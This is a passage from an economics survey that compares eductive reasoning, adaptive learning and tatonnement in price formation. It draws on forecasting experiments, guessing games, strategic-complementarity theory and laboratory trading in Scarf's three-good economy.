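Instant convergence was rare even where eductive reasoning should work. Only 13 of the 53 lone forecasters were close to the equilibrium from the start and stayed there, so most either did not solve the equation at once or tried other numbers first. A group member has good reason to doubt that two strangers will do better. Groups did best when α was close to zero. At α = −0.5, they converged in about half the time lone forecasters took, probably because averaging three forecasts cancels some individual mistakes.

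The six failures to converge are hard to explain with the version of adaptive learning that Bao and Duffy test, in which people average all past prices, because 50 periods should have been enough for prices to settle. Other versions could explain them. If people move their forecast a fixed fraction of the way toward the latest price, a market with α = −4 settles only if that fraction is below 0.4. Groups that reacted more strongly would fail to converge even if nobody reasoned about the others. Bao and Duffy checked the extreme case, in which people expect the last price again, and found only 9 such people out of 176. They did not test the cases in between.

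The decision times are also ambiguous. People took longer to make their first forecast when α was −2 or −4, which Bao and Duffy interpret as a sign that the task was harder. But the longest times came from people forecasting alone when α was −4, who had no rivals to think about.

### Who was reasoning about whom

Bao and Duffy also classified participants as eductive if their first forecast was exactly the equilibrium price, or between 30 and 32 when α was −0.9, and as adaptive if their forecasts closely followed the average of past prices. Of the 123 people in groups, 35 counted as eductive, 34 as adaptive and 54 as neither. But in a questionnaire at the end, 42 said they had made calculations from α or eliminated unlikely numbers, and 68 said they had relied on past prices.

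The two methods agreed for 43 of the 65 people whom both placed in one of the two types, only moderately better than the half or so that chance would produce. A referee objected that two of the questionnaire's answers counted as eductive and only one as adaptive. Bao and Duffy replied that the two eductive answers match the individual and social forms of eductive learning, and that they had listed the adaptive answer first to make it more prominent.

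However, a first forecast does not show whether someone reasoned about rivals or only solved an equation. Of the 53 lone forecasters, 12 also counted as eductive, although they had no rivals. The difference matters in the groups at α = −4, where ten of the 30 people opened with exactly 12, yet none of the markets converged from the first period. A simple example illustrates Guesnerie's objection to rational expectations. Suppose that one person forecasts 12 while the other two forecast 15 and 20. The average is about 15.7, the price falls to zero, and the person who solved the equation earns nothing. By the formula above, the best forecast against those two would have been about 5.7.

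Bao and Duffy also simulated both theories and compared the results with participants' actual forecasts. Adaptive learning came closer on average in all seven treatments where the eductive theory makes a definite prediction. The comparison favored adaptive learning, though, because each adaptive simulation began from the participants' actual first forecast, whereas the eductive one assumed the equilibrium throughout. Bao and Duffy conclude that participants used a mixture of adaptive and eductive learning.

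### How many steps people take

The guessing game measures depth of reasoning more directly. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. No guess above 67 makes sense, and if everyone realizes this, no guess above 44 does either. Repeating the argument leads to 0. In her 1995 experiments with this game, Rosemarie Nagel instead counted steps of reasoning starting from 50. Someone who expects the others to pick at random, averaging 50, guesses 33, and someone who expects the others to guess 33 guesses 22.

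According to Evans and colleagues, average guesses are typically over 30 when people play once, and winning guesses are over 20, even among chess grandmasters. The average guess is therefore about one step of reasoning from the midpoint, and the winning guess is about two steps away. When the same people play again, guesses fall toward 0, but players deepen their reasoning only slowly.

These numbers measure people's opinions of each other as well as their own ability. A grandmaster who works out that the equilibrium is 0 and guesses 0 will lose to someone who guesses 20. In both the guessing game and the farm markets, a person who stops after two steps of reasoning may have judged the others correctly.

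Limited depth of reasoning fits the pattern in Bao and Duffy's groups. Suppose a forecaster starts from the fact that nobody can forecast below zero and uses the three-person formula to work out successive ceilings and floors. At α = −0.5, the forecaster needs four bounds to bring the whole remaining range within 3 of the equilibrium. At −0.9 it takes five, and at −2 it takes ten. At −4, the first ceiling is 25.7 and no floor above zero ever follows. Hardly anyone in a guessing game reasons for ten steps, so it is not surprising that no group at −2 converged from the first period, although in principle all of them could have. Slower convergence at larger absolute values of α isn't by itself evidence of reasoning, because Bao and Duffy's simulated adaptive learners also took longer there.

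### Six forecasters and a change of rule

Evans, Gibbs and McGough ran a larger version of the experiment to test the model of mixed reasoning described in the previous section. They put 372 people into 62 markets of six, with α set to −0.9, −2 or 0.5. Markets where α was −0.9 or 0.5 usually settled within ten rounds. Markets where α was −2 never met the standard for convergence, which required the price to be within 3 of the equilibrium in 85% of rounds.

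Gaballo's lower bound is −1.5 for six people and −3 for three, so a market with α = −2 should fail to converge with six people but converge with three. All 11 of Bao and Duffy's groups at −2 did converge, so the two experiments together fit the predicted effect of group size. The comparison is loose because the experiments also differed in their instructions, payments and definitions of convergence. Evans and colleagues give the bound as −N/(N − 1), which is −1.2 for six people. The algebra above supports Gaballo's own version, but −2 is below both values for six people.

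The new feature was an announcement, made in some markets after 19 rounds, that the 60 in the price rule would become 90. In a market with α = −0.9 that had settled at 31.6, someone who ignored the news would forecast 31.6 again. Someone who expected the others to do that would forecast 61.6. Further steps of this reasoning would give 34.6 and then 58.9, on either side of the new equilibrium of 47.4. The shared history therefore provides a starting point for counting steps, which the first round of an ordinary experiment lacks. The table shows the share of people whose forecasts fell within 3 of each prediction, across all three values of α. Only some markets had a second announcement.

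| Forecast matches | Round 1 | First announcement | Second announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steps | 15% | 7% | 5% |
| One step | 7% | 24% | 14% |
| Two steps | 7% | 6% | 4% |
| Three steps | 3% | 3% | 5% |
| Equilibrium | 16% | 25% | 38% |
| None of these | 53% | 36% | 34% |

Only about 40% of the forecasts in the equilibrium row were exactly the equilibrium price, and some of the rest may have come from people who took more than three steps. Some matches must also be accidental. In the markets with negative α, five bands that are each 6 wide can cover up to a third of the prices between 0 and 90, so random forecasts would often land in one. Chance is a less likely explanation for the whole pattern, though, because in announcement rounds, people whose forecasts matched three steps thought for about 20 seconds longer than those whose forecasts matched none.

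People who made large errors after an announcement were more likely to change their depth of reasoning, and some who had reasoned deeply switched to fewer steps. Participants also said afterwards that the equations mattered more to them, and past prices less, than to the others. They can't all have been right, and common knowledge of rationality is hard to reach when each person believes the others are less analytical.

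The model that combines learning, reasoning and changes in depth fitted prices better than adaptive learning alone at all three values of α. But at α = −2 it did not fit significantly better than assuming the price is always at equilibrium, even though forecasts in those markets varied widely.

Both theories predict less accurately when a higher forecast raises the price, as it does for shares and other assets. Under either adaptive learning or eductive reasoning, the market should settle whenever α is between 0 and 1, but Bao and Duffy note that earlier asset-market experiments with α close to 1 produced bubbles and crashes. In the newer experiment, the market with α = 0.5 settled quickly, so the instability seems to begin nearer to 1.

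### Forecasts are not orders

The computer set how much each participant's farm sold, as if the farm took the price as given, and participants were paid only for the accuracy of their forecasts. Bao and Duffy chose this design so that nobody would have a reason to use market power. The forecasting game's only Nash equilibrium is therefore the competitive price. A tatonnement would settle at the same price, so the experiment can't show any difference between the equilibrium price and the tatonnement price.

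Paying participants by profit would give them a reason to hold back some of their crop, which is under-revelation. In the wheat market of the previous section, an accurate lone forecaster predicts a price of 40. A lone farmer who owned the whole market and wanted the most profit would grow 30 units instead of 40 and sell them at 45. Three equal farmers who each chose the best reply to the others would grow 36 units in total and sell them at 42, and they might also try to collude. A participant who is good at predicting prices may not be good at choosing the most profitable order, because that requires working out how much one's own order moves the price and how rivals will respond to the same incentive.

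The participants also knew the demand and supply rule exactly and could see that everyone else knew it too. Traders rarely have this information, and Bao and Duffy acknowledge that it strongly favours the eductive theory. In most markets, traders have to infer what others want from their orders, and can change or withdraw their own orders as the price moves. Forecasting experiments leave out both the inference and the revision, so they can show how far people reason about each other's expectations but not whether they would state their demands honestly to an auctioneer.

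## Price setters for many goods at once

The price that clears one market usually depends on the prices in others. When margarine becomes more expensive, some people switch to butter, and the price that would clear the butter market rises. Walras left all these prices to one process of adjustment. Milgrom and Roberts (1991), in *Adaptive and sophisticated learning in normal form games*, instead imagined a separate market maker for each good, whose only aim is to set a price that clears that good's market. To do so, each market maker has to predict what the others will charge, so setting prices becomes a game.

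The two economists studied this game when all the goods are gross substitutes. They found that prices converge to the competitive equilibrium if and only if the sequence of prices is consistent with adaptive learning by the market makers. Tatonnement and reasoning about the other market makers both lead to the same prices. These approaches agree much more closely than they did for Guesnerie's farmers, and their agreement depends on how each market maker's best price responds to the others' prices.

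### Butter and margarine

Suppose that butter costs b, margarine costs m and all other prices are fixed. Excess demand is 10 − 2b + m for butter and 10 − 2m + b for margarine. The butter market maker clears the market by charging 5 + m/2, which is 15 if margarine costs 20 and 20 if it costs 30. The best price for each good rises with the price of the other.

Suppose it is common knowledge that both prices will lie between 0 and 40. The butter market maker should then charge at least 5 and at most 25. A price of 30, for example, leaves butter unsold whatever margarine costs, and a price of 25 always leaves less unsold. The same holds for margarine. If margarine will cost between 5 and 25, the right price for butter is between 7.5 and 17.5, and the same reasoning then narrows the range to between 8.75 and 13.75. Repeating it brings both prices toward 10, where both markets clear.

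A tatonnement that starts at 40 for both goods and uses a step size of 0.5 produces the upper limits, because b + 0.5 × (10 − 2b + m) equals 5 + m/2. If it starts at 0, it produces the lower limits. The farmers' reasoning in the onion market also followed a tatonnement with a particular step size, but that step was too large to converge. For butter and margarine, any step below two-thirds converges, including 0.5. The table compares the reasoning with a tatonnement that starts at 40 and uses a smaller step of 0.1.

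| Round of reasoning | Prices still possible | Adjustments before the cautious tatonnement enters this range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 to 25 | 7 |
| 2 | 7.5 to 17.5 | 14 |
| 3 | 8.75 to 13.75 | 20 |
| 4 | 9.38 to 11.88 | 27 |

### Why the limits are themselves equilibria

The general result comes from *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990), which studies games where each player gains more from increasing their action when others increase theirs, so that best replies rise together. Its examples include bank runs, arms races and the adoption of new technology.

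If every market maker charged the highest possible price, each one's best reply would be the most it could sensibly charge, because lower prices elsewhere would only reduce its best reply. Everyone can therefore discard any price above that level and repeat the argument from the new ceilings. The ceilings fall with each round and approach a limit. At the limit, each price is a best reply to the others, since otherwise another round would lower it further. The limiting prices are therefore a Nash equilibrium. The same argument, starting from the lowest possible prices, gives another equilibrium, and every price not discarded lies between the two.

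If the game has only one equilibrium, the ceilings and floors meet there and the game is dominance-solvable. If it has several, the reasoning stops at the highest and lowest equilibria, and Milgrom and Roberts admit that the gap between them can be too wide to be of much help. The two traders in the first section have this problem because they could meet in the morning or the afternoon.

If all goods are gross substitutes, there can be only one equilibrium. Only relative prices matter to buyers and sellers, so multiplying every price by the same number, including the price of money, changes no excess demand. Suppose there were a high and a low equilibrium, and that the price of butter differed by the largest proportion, being 50% higher in the high equilibrium. If every price in the low equilibrium rises by 50%, all markets still clear. Moving from there to the high equilibrium leaves the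 price of butter unchanged, lowers the price of money, and raises no other price. Under gross substitutes, these falls reduce excess demand for butter, so the butter market can't clear in the high equilibrium.

Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz had worked out the corresponding theory of tatonnement three decades earlier. In papers from 1958 and 1959, the second written with Henry Block, they showed that continuous price adjustment reaches the equilibrium when all goods are gross substitutes. Without this property, prices may never settle, as Herbert Scarf showed in 1960 with a three-good economy.

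### What the market makers have to learn

The 1991 result covers many kinds of learning. Milgrom and Roberts were dissatisfied with the oldest model, in which players expect others to repeat their last move, because it has people make predictable mistakes without noticing. Their own condition is much weaker. In the 1990 version, behaviour is adaptive if, for any past date, the players eventually choose only actions that make sense given what the others have done since that date. Market makers who respond to yesterday's prices or to an average of past prices meet this condition, and they need not all use the same rule or adjust at the same time.

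Suppose that butter and margarine prices have so far ranged from 0 to 40. Adaptive market makers will eventually charge between 5 and 25. Once the earlier prices are far enough in the past to ignore, they will charge between 7.5 and 17.5, and so on. Each stage of learning gives the same range as the corresponding round of reasoning. Conversely, if prices approach the equilibrium, each one gets closer to being a best reply to the others, so market makers who allow for small errors could have chosen them by learning.

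This makes the reasoning test very hard to apply. Even the cautious tatonnement in the table counts as adaptive learning, although nobody in it forecasts anything. Adaptive learning also requires little knowledge. Milgrom and Roberts point out that players who don't know one another's payoffs, or even how many others there are, can qualify as adaptive learners by experimenting and keeping what works, if one ignores the rounds in which they experiment. Reasoning requires much more, because the butter market maker has to know the excess demand for margarine and be sure that the other market maker wants only to clear the market. As with the grain sellers, one could tell only from the early prices whether the market makers had reasoned this way.

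Milgrom and Roberts see the overlap as an advantage. Most real situations have imperfect precedents, so they expect people to combine reasoning with observation. In these games, a theorist can predict the same range of behaviour without knowing how much people rely on each.

### When best replies do not all rise together

The butter market maker's reasoning used only definite guesses about the price of margarine, but an uncertain person might weigh several possible prices by their probabilities. Hervé Moulin showed in 1984 that this simplification does no harm in what were later called nice games, where each player chooses a number from an interval and, whatever the others do, the player's payoff rises to a single peak and then falls as that number increases. Borgers and Janssen (1995), in *On the Dominance Solvability of Large Cournot Games*, explain that in these games eliminating dominated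 actions has the same result as eliminating actions that are not best replies to any definite guess. Battigalli (2026), in *Nice Games*, adds that the players' attitudes to risk make no difference in these games when actions fully determine the outcome.

Moulin's *Dominance solvability and cournot stability* also compared deduction with a process in which everyone repeatedly chooses the best reply to the previous round. Borgers and Janssen apply this comparison to industries of identical firms that choose quantities, where deduction singles out the equilibrium exactly when repeated best replies converge to it from every starting point.

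The first section's market with three grain sellers has only one equilibrium, in which each brings 3 sacks, but deduction stalled there after one step. Repeated best replies fail there too, because sellers who all start with 6 sacks alternate between 6 and none forever. When a seller's best quantity falls as the others bring more, a unique equilibrium is not enough for deduction to succeed. *A fixed point characterization of the dominancesolvability of lattice games* (2007) gives the exact condition, that only one combination of actions returns to itself after two rounds of best replies. With three sellers, this happens when all bring 0, all bring 3 or all bring 6. With two sellers, it happens only when both bring 4.

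With two sellers, one can avoid the problem by measuring the second seller's action as the number of sacks left at home. Each seller's best reply then rises with the other's action, and the 1990 theorem applies. This does not work with three sellers, because reversing the measure for one of them leaves two whose best replies still fall as the other's action rises.

Some markets mix the two patterns. For example, three market makers might each price one good, with all three equilibrium prices at 10. The best price for each of the first two goods rises by 0.6 when either of the other prices rises by 1. The best price for the third rises by 0.6 when the first price rises by 1, but falls by 0.6 when the second does. If all three start at 11, repeated best replies take the first two prices to 11.2, 10.72, 10.43 and on towards 10, while the third goes straight to 10. If the market makers know only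 that prices will be between 9 and 11, however, the third has to allow for the first price being 11 and the second 9, which would call for a price of 11.2. The range of possible prices therefore widens to between 8.8 and 11.2, so reasoning about rivals does not narrow prices to 10, even though repeated best replies converge there.

This cannot happen when all replies rise, because everyone then has the same worst case, with all other prices at their ceilings or all at their floors. Hefti (2014), in *The relationship between stability and uniqueness*, proves a local version for games in which only the sum of the others' actions matters. In these games, if replies don't fall, then uniqueness, stability under several kinds of adjustment and success in deduction are equivalent. Hefti also extends the link between uniqueness and stability to Walrasian prices. Guesnerie and Jara-Moroni (2009),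 in *Expectational coordination in simple economic contexts*, likewise find that their tests of local stability give the same result only when replies all rise or all fall.

It isn't clear how often the favourable case occurs. In *Strategic substitutabilities versus strategic complementarities*, Guesnerie (2005) suggests that the theory of rising replies gives clear results but covers few cases, and argues that falling replies tend to dominate in many models of whole economies.

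### Who sets the price, and who reports demand

The market makers reach the competitive price partly because they have no other goal. Suppose that at prices b for butter and m for margarine, buyers want 60 − 2b + m units of butter and a seller has 50, so excess demand is 10 − 2b + m, and likewise for margarine. If the two sellers set the prices themselves to maximize their own revenue, the best price for butter is 15 + m/4. Starting from a range of 0 to 40, the sellers can narrow both prices to between 15 and 25, then to between 18.75 and 21.25, and so on toward 20. At that price, each sells 40 units and leaves 10 unsold.

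Their reasoning converges faster than the market makers' did, but to twice the price. Milgrom and Roberts proved in 1990 that price competition between firms with substitute products is dominance-solvable for linear demand and several other common forms, so this convergence is a general feature of such markets. Having market makers set the price answers Arrow's question of who sets it, but the model doesn't explain why anyone would do the job without a share of the profit.

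Buyers and sellers in the 1991 model remain price takers who report their true demand. If one large butter buyer instead asks for 3 units fewer than they want at every price, excess demand for butter appears to be 7 − 2b + m. The market makers then reason correctly from the reported demand to prices of 8 for butter and 9 for margarine, but at those prices true demand for butter exceeds supply by 3 units. Getting buyers to report honestly is a separate problem, which some auctions solve for bidders who regard the items on sale as substitutes.

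### Households that must guess tomorrow's prices

Price setters benefit more than anyone else when goods are gross substitutes. Market makers for the barley and oats in the section on farmers could find the equilibrium by reasoning if farmers planted only after hearing the prices, because the best price for barley would rise by only 0.29 when the price of oats rose by 1. The farmers in that section could not, even though the two crops were gross substitutes.

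Calvo Pardo and Guesnerie (2004), in *Eductive Stability in Sequential Exchange Economies*, found a similar problem in an economy without production. Households receive and trade goods in each of two periods, and in the first they can also save or borrow by trading an asset that pays out in the second. They submit complete demand schedules to the markets in each period, so finding the prices that clear the current markets is straightforward. But how much households save depends on the prices they expect in the second period, and their savings affect those prices by determining who will have money to spend then.

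An example shows how this can go wrong. Two groups of equal size each own half of today's apples. Tomorrow the bread lovers will receive 80% of the bread and 20% of the cheese, and they want only bread. The cheese lovers will receive the rest and want only cheese. Everyone divides their wealth equally between the two days and can borrow or lend today, with repayment in cheese tomorrow. In equilibrium, a unit of bread costs one unit of cheese and nobody borrows.

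If everyone expects bread to cost 1.1 units of cheese, the bread lovers expect to be richer tomorrow, so they borrow to eat more apples today. Repaying the loans leaves them less to spend on bread, whose price turns out to be 0.925. If everyone had expected 0.925, the price would have been about 1.06. Each error is three-quarters the size of the last and in the opposite direction, so repeating this step gives prices that converge to 1. Calvo Pardo and Guesnerie call an equilibrium iteratively expectationally stable if prices converge to it in this way. All households are assumed to share the same expectation at each step.

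Their second test, a form of eductive stability, lets expectations differ. As in the test that the wheat market passed, beliefs within some small range around the equilibrium must lead to a price within that range. Suppose the bread lovers in the example expect 1.1 and the cheese lovers expect 0.9. The cheese lovers expect to be slightly poorer tomorrow and are keener to lend, so the bread lovers borrow more than before. The price falls to 0.875, outside the range of their beliefs.

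The two tests differ because shared expectations let some reactions cancel. A rise of 0.1 in the bread lovers' expected price lowers the actual price by 0.1, while the same rise in the cheese lovers' expected price raises it by 0.025. These effects partly offset each other if both groups expect the same price, but add up if the groups are wrong in opposite directions. Calvo Pardo and Guesnerie prove that any equilibrium that passes the second test also passes the first, and that an equilibrium passes the second test if the sizes of all households' reactions, suitably measured, add up to less than 1. In the example they add up to 1.25.

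All the goods in this example are gross substitutes, because a rise in the price of any good makes its owners richer, and they spend part of the gain on the other goods. Yet the equilibrium fails the second test. If the bread lovers owned 90% of the bread and 10% of the cheese, it would fail the first test as well, because each error would be twice the size of the one before.

The result depends instead on how savings respond to expected prices and how tomorrow's prices respond to savings. Calvo Pardo and Guesnerie note that the equilibrium passes both tests if savings hardly depend on expected prices. It also passes if all households divide tomorrow's spending among the goods in nearly the same way, because moving purchasing power between households then barely changes total demand. In the example, the bread price is sensitive to borrowing because the two groups want different things, and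 because a fall in the price of bread makes the bread lovers poorer still.

Ghosal (1994), in *Eductive Stability in a Two Period Economy*, had identified the same two sources of instability and proved that the equilibrium is eductively stable when both effects are weak. Guesnerie's 2020 survey adds that the converse often holds.

In 1994 Yves Balasko described a calculation that finds the equilibrium prices of two periods in turn, assuming that traders can buy tomorrow's goods today at announced prices. It converges with gross substitutes, and its formulas look much like those of the household model. Calvo Pardo and Guesnerie warn that the resemblance is superficial, because simulations by Guesnerie and Thorsten Hens showed that the two convergence problems are unconnected. Balasko's result therefore does not show that gross substitutes make the household model converge.

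Such forward markets would make a large difference to the bread and cheese lovers. Guesnerie (2006), in *General equilibrium, coordination and multiplicity on spot markets*, explains that, if financial markets are complete enough, trading everything in advance leads to the same equilibrium allocations as trading period by period with correct foresight. But the traders no longer have to guess tomorrow's prices. Suppose one market maker announces a price today for tomorrow's bread and another does the same for tomorrow's cheese, both measured in apples. The market-clearing price of bread rises by only a sixth of any rise in the price of cheese, and vice versa. If the market makers know only that both prices will be between 0 and 2, one round of reasoning narrows the range to 0.83 to 1.17, and a second narrows it to 0.97 to 1.03.

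## Laboratory trading in Scarf's three-good economy

In the worked examples so far, an auctioneer who moved prices in small enough steps always reached the equilibrium, even where traders could not deduce it. Herbert Scarf's 1960 economy is the standard counterexample. Anyone who knows the whole economy can find its only equilibrium with a little algebra, but a tatonnement circles around it forever. Experimenters have since asked people to trade in this economy without an auctioneer. Prices mostly circled the equilibrium, as the tatonnement rule would suggest, instead of going straight to it, as deduction would suggest.

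### Why the auctioneer never arrives

Goeree and Lindsay (2012), in *Stabilizing the Economy*, call Scarf's three goods apples, bananas and coconuts. A third of the traders own one apple each and want apples and bananas in equal amounts, so an apple without a matching banana is worth nothing to them. Another third own a banana each and want bananas and coconuts, and the rest own a coconut each and want coconuts and apples. All three markets clear only when an apple and a banana each cost one coconut. Everyone then swaps half of what they own for half a unit of the other good they want.

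Suppose instead that an apple costs 1 and a banana costs 0.5. An apple owner sells a third of the apple and buys two-thirds of a banana to match the two-thirds of an apple left. A coconut owner swaps half a coconut for half an apple. For every three traders, one owner of each good, buyers want half an apple and sellers offer a third, so apples are short by a sixth. The banana owner sells two-thirds of a banana, which is what the apple owner wants. The auctioneer therefore raises the price of apples and leaves the price of bananas unchanged.

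In general, if apples cost a and bananas cost b, the excess demands for each trio are

apples: 1/(1 + a) − b/(a + b)

bananas: a/(a + b) − 1/(1 + b)

These simplify to two conditions. Apples are short whenever bananas cost less than 1, whatever the price of apples, and bananas are short whenever apples cost more than 1. Raising the price of apples can't end a shortage of apples. Coconut owners buy fewer apples, but apple owners also sell fewer, because each apple now buys more bananas.

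The table follows the auctioneer once around the equilibrium. Between the rows, both prices are changing.

| Apple price | Banana price | Excess demand for apples | Excess demand for bananas | What the auctioneer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0 | raises apples |
| 1.61 | 1 | 0 | 0.12 | raises bananas |
| 1 | 1.61 | −0.12 | 0 | lowers apples |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0 | −0.17 | lowers bananas |
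| 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0 | raises apples again |

On a graph with apple prices along the bottom and banana prices up the side, this path runs counterclockwise. Goeree and Lindsay prove that it is a closed loop by showing that a × b × e^(−(a² + b²)/2) stays constant along it. This quantity is 0.27 on the loop and 0.37 at the equilibrium, so prices that start on the loop cannot reach the equilibrium.

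Their proof assumes that prices move continuously. If the auctioneer moves prices in separate steps, each step overshoots the curve and lands slightly further from equilibrium. Near the equilibrium, a step size of 1 increases the distance by about 3% per adjustment. Smaller steps, the remedy that worked for onions, slow this drift but never reverse it. Adding more traders of each type doesn't help either, even if they all state their demands honestly.

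The market makers of the previous section would also be stuck. If the one in charge of apples expects bananas to cost 0.9, no apple price clears the apple market, and the shortage approaches zero only as the price falls toward zero or rises without limit. Reasoning about the other market maker worked for butter and margarine because they were gross substitutes, but apples and bananas are complements for the people who own apples.

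### Fifteen traders in a double auction

Anderson, Plott and colleagues (2004), in *Global instability in experimental general equilibrium*, had people trade in Scarf's economy through continuous double auctions. In these auctions, which most stock exchanges use, anyone can post an offer to buy or sell at any time, and a trade takes place as soon as two offers match. Nobody announces a price for everyone, and people trade at prices that do not clear the market, as Bertrand thought real traders would.

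*Equilibrium, Equilibration, Information and Multiple Markets* (Plott 2001) describes the design and a set of replications over the internet. Fifteen people traded, five of each type. Cash replaced coconuts, and the amounts were larger: each person started with 10 apples, 20 bananas or 400 units of cash. The equilibrium prices were therefore 40 for an apple and 20 for a banana. At the end of each trading period, the experimenters paid people according to the goods they held, then restored everyone's original holdings.

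The experimenters could change the predicted price path by changing which goods traders started with, while keeping their preferences the same. If each trader starts with one of the two goods they want, as in Scarf's economy, the tatonnement rule predicts that prices will circle in one direction. If each starts with the other good they want, it predicts that prices will circle in the opposite direction. If each starts with the good they have no use for, it predicts that prices will converge. Traders who have no use for their starting good sell all of it at any price, so a higher price for a good reduces demand for it without reducing its supply.

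Deduction gives the same forecast in all three versions, because the equilibrium prices are always 40 and 20. The tatonnement rule gives a different forecast for each version, and Anderson and colleagues found that average prices followed the matching forecast each time. Within a period, prices showed only a weak tendency to follow the predicted path. In Plott's convergent example, the price of apples rose to about twice its equilibrium level, but by the fourth period both prices were almost exactly at equilibrium. In the other two versions, prices circled in the predicted directions, although one path was long and thin and another was box-shaped.

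Fukuda, Sato and colleagues (2020), in *Walrasian Dynamics with Endowment Changes*, found a similar pattern with two goods. In four sessions of 20 students each, they changed the traders' endowments partway through without announcing when. The main equilibrium price barely moved, from 176 to 166 or the reverse, but the tatonnement rule's prediction switched from convergence to drift or the reverse. Prices that had been moving away from the equilibrium began to return, and prices near it moved away. The evidence against deduction is a little weaker here, because the unstable version also has extreme equilibria in which one good is nearly worthless.

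### Circles, spirals and excess demand

In 2001, it was still unclear whether prices in Scarf's economy circle forever. Plott thought they might be spiralling slowly inward, and no experiment had run long enough to tell. In *Divergence and Convergence in Scarf Cycle Environments*, Gillen, Hirota and colleagues (2018) instead chose payoffs and holdings for which the tatonnement rule predicts an outward spiral. They ran six sessions at the California Institute of Technology in 2002 and 2003, three with a predicted clockwise path and three with a counterclockwise one. In five of the six, they started everyone near the equilibrium by requiring all practice trades to be at a price of 25.

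Prices rotated in the predicted direction and completed a full turn in two sessions. They also moved away from equilibrium, with the average distance rising from about 18 units of cash at the start to about 37 at the end. The trend was upward in all six sessions, but it was statistically clear in only two of them individually.

In *Market design and the stability of general equilibrium* (2016), Goeree and Lindsay later repeated the original counterclockwise version, for which the rule predicts that prices spiral neither inward nor outward. Prices circled with no statistically significant trend in either direction. In the last seven periods of every session, average prices were never within 3.5 units of the equilibrium for both goods.

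| | Gillen and colleagues | Goeree and Lindsay |
|---|---|---|
| Double auction sessions | 6 | 6 |
| Traders per session | 9 to 18 | 15 |
| Trading periods | 9 to 19 | 15 (10 in one session) |
| Both prices moved as excess demand predicted | 52 of 124 cases | 48 of 85 cases |
| Same, if directions were random | 25% | 25% |
| Share of possible gains that traders achieved | about 75% | 77% |

These counts require the rule to get both prices right at once. Taking the goods separately, Goeree and Lindsay found that 131 of 170 price changes, or 77%, had the same sign as the good's excess demand. The rule predicted the direction of rotation even better, with prices moving counterclockwise in 79 of 85 pairs of periods. Gillen and colleagues found that a shortage of one good had at most a small effect on the other good's price, and that a good's own shortage mattered much more, as Walras assumed.

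The unsettled prices reduced traders' earnings. Traders in the double auctions earned 77% of the maximum, but Goeree and Lindsay calculate that they would get 67% even at completely wrong prices, because the fruit is valuable to whoever ends up with matching amounts. The double auctions therefore achieved only 31% of the possible improvement over that baseline. Apple owners took about half of all earnings and banana owners about a fifth. Gillen and colleagues found that traders usually stopped well before the end of a period, with gains still available. Reaching those gains would often have required three people to trade at once, and a double auction matches only two.

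### What the traders would have had to know

Plott's traders knew only their own payoffs and holdings. To work out the equilibrium, they would have needed to know what each of the three types owned and wanted, and that the types were equally numerous. With that information the algebra is short, but each trader, like Guesnerie's farmers, would also have to expect the others to act on the answer.

Even if an apple owner works out that apples should cost 40, selling near the going price of 25 is safer. Holding out for 40 may leave the owner with ten apples and no bananas at the end of the period, a combination that earns nothing.

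Knowing about the cycle would not have helped much either. In many markets, people who expect a price to rise buy early and store the goods, which evens out predictable swings. Here the experimenters took back all holdings at the end of each period, so nobody could buy cheap apples in one period and sell them in the next. Traders could still speculate within a period, but buying apples early in anticipation of a price rise pushes the price further along the predicted path.

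Goeree and Lindsay remark that their participants did not find the equilibrium of the double auction by reasoning. But these traders mostly had to infer other people's wants from their offers, so the experiments don't show what people would do if the screen listed all three types' payoffs and holdings, as Bao and Duffy's screen listed the price rule. That version would distinguish a lack of information from a lack of reasoning.

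Gintis (2007), in *The dynamics of general equilibrium*, argues that the tatonnement is unstable because its prices are public, which makes everyone change their behaviour in the same direction at the same time. When each trader in his model has only private information about prices, prices settle down in economies where the tatonnement is unstable. Double auction prices are public, so the laboratory cycles fit his argument, but these experiments did not vary whether traders could see prices.

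### Submitting a whole schedule

A real auctioneer would not have helped the traders, and Scarf's mathematics is only one reason. Plott reports that laboratory tatonnements with several goods have been a major failure and that many ended without any trades. Participants did not have to honour the quantities they stated, so they strategically stated amounts they did not mean.

Goeree and Lindsay therefore designed a call market for Scarf's economy. Each trader submits a schedule of how much they would buy at each of a list of prices, and cannot change it afterward. A computer adds up the schedules, finds the prices at which all markets clear and carries out every trade at those prices.

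The computer's method draws on the mathematician Stephen Smale's adaptation of Newton's method for solving equations. It uses the slopes of the schedules as well as the size of each shortage. Suppose apples cost 1 and bananas 0.9, so apples are short. A tatonnement raises the price of apples, which are already at their equilibrium price. Smale's method uses the schedules to trace the shortage to the low price of bananas, and raises that price instead. In Scarf's economy, Smale's method leads to the equilibrium from any starting prices.

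This works only if people submit honest schedules. Goeree and Lindsay prove that an honest schedule is weakly dominant, meaning that no other schedule does better, whatever the others submit. They allow only schedules in which, when a good's price rises, a trader never wants more of it but always spends more on it. Honest traders can meet both conditions. Under these limits, an apple owner can get more bananas only by giving up more apples. An honest schedule leaves the owner with equal amounts of both, and only matched pairs are worth anything, so trading away more apples would leave the owner with fewer pairs.

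A price taker and a strategist therefore submit the same schedule, so under-revelation has no advantage, and the strategic account predicts the same price as Walras's. This result depends on Scarf's unusual economy and on the limits on schedules. Without those limits, submitting an honest schedule is a best reply when the other traders do the same, but not always when they don't. With other preferences and endowments, honesty is only approximately the best reply, and only when each trader is small compared with the market.

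People in experiments often fail to choose dominant strategies, so theory alone could not settle the matter. Goeree and Lindsay compared six sessions of the schedule market with their six double auction sessions, with 180 participants in all. In the schedule market, apple prices averaged 40.6 and banana prices 22.2, close to the equilibrium of 40 and 20. One session was less accurate, with bananas averaging 28.2. Traders achieved 95% of the possible gains, and the worst schedule session did better than the best double auction session. The three types of trader earned roughly equal amounts.

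Prices were near the equilibrium from the first period. Traders didn't need to work out the equilibrium to get there, because each only had to say what he or she wanted at each price, and the computer calculated the market prices from these schedules. In the forecasting experiments, such a start would have suggested that people had reasoned their way to the equilibrium. Goeree and Lindsay prove that prices still converge over several periods if everyone submits the right quantity at last period's prices but makes the same kind of error at all other prices.

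### How prices move within a period

The tatonnement rule predicts changes in average prices between periods better than it predicts price changes between individual trades. In Goeree and Lindsay's double auctions, it correctly predicted the direction of 67% of trade-to-trade changes in apple prices and 58% of those in banana prices. Asparouhova, Bossaerts and Ledyard (2020), in *Price Formation in Multiple, Simultaneous Continuous Double Auctions*, think that excess demand is the wrong quantity to use over such short times.

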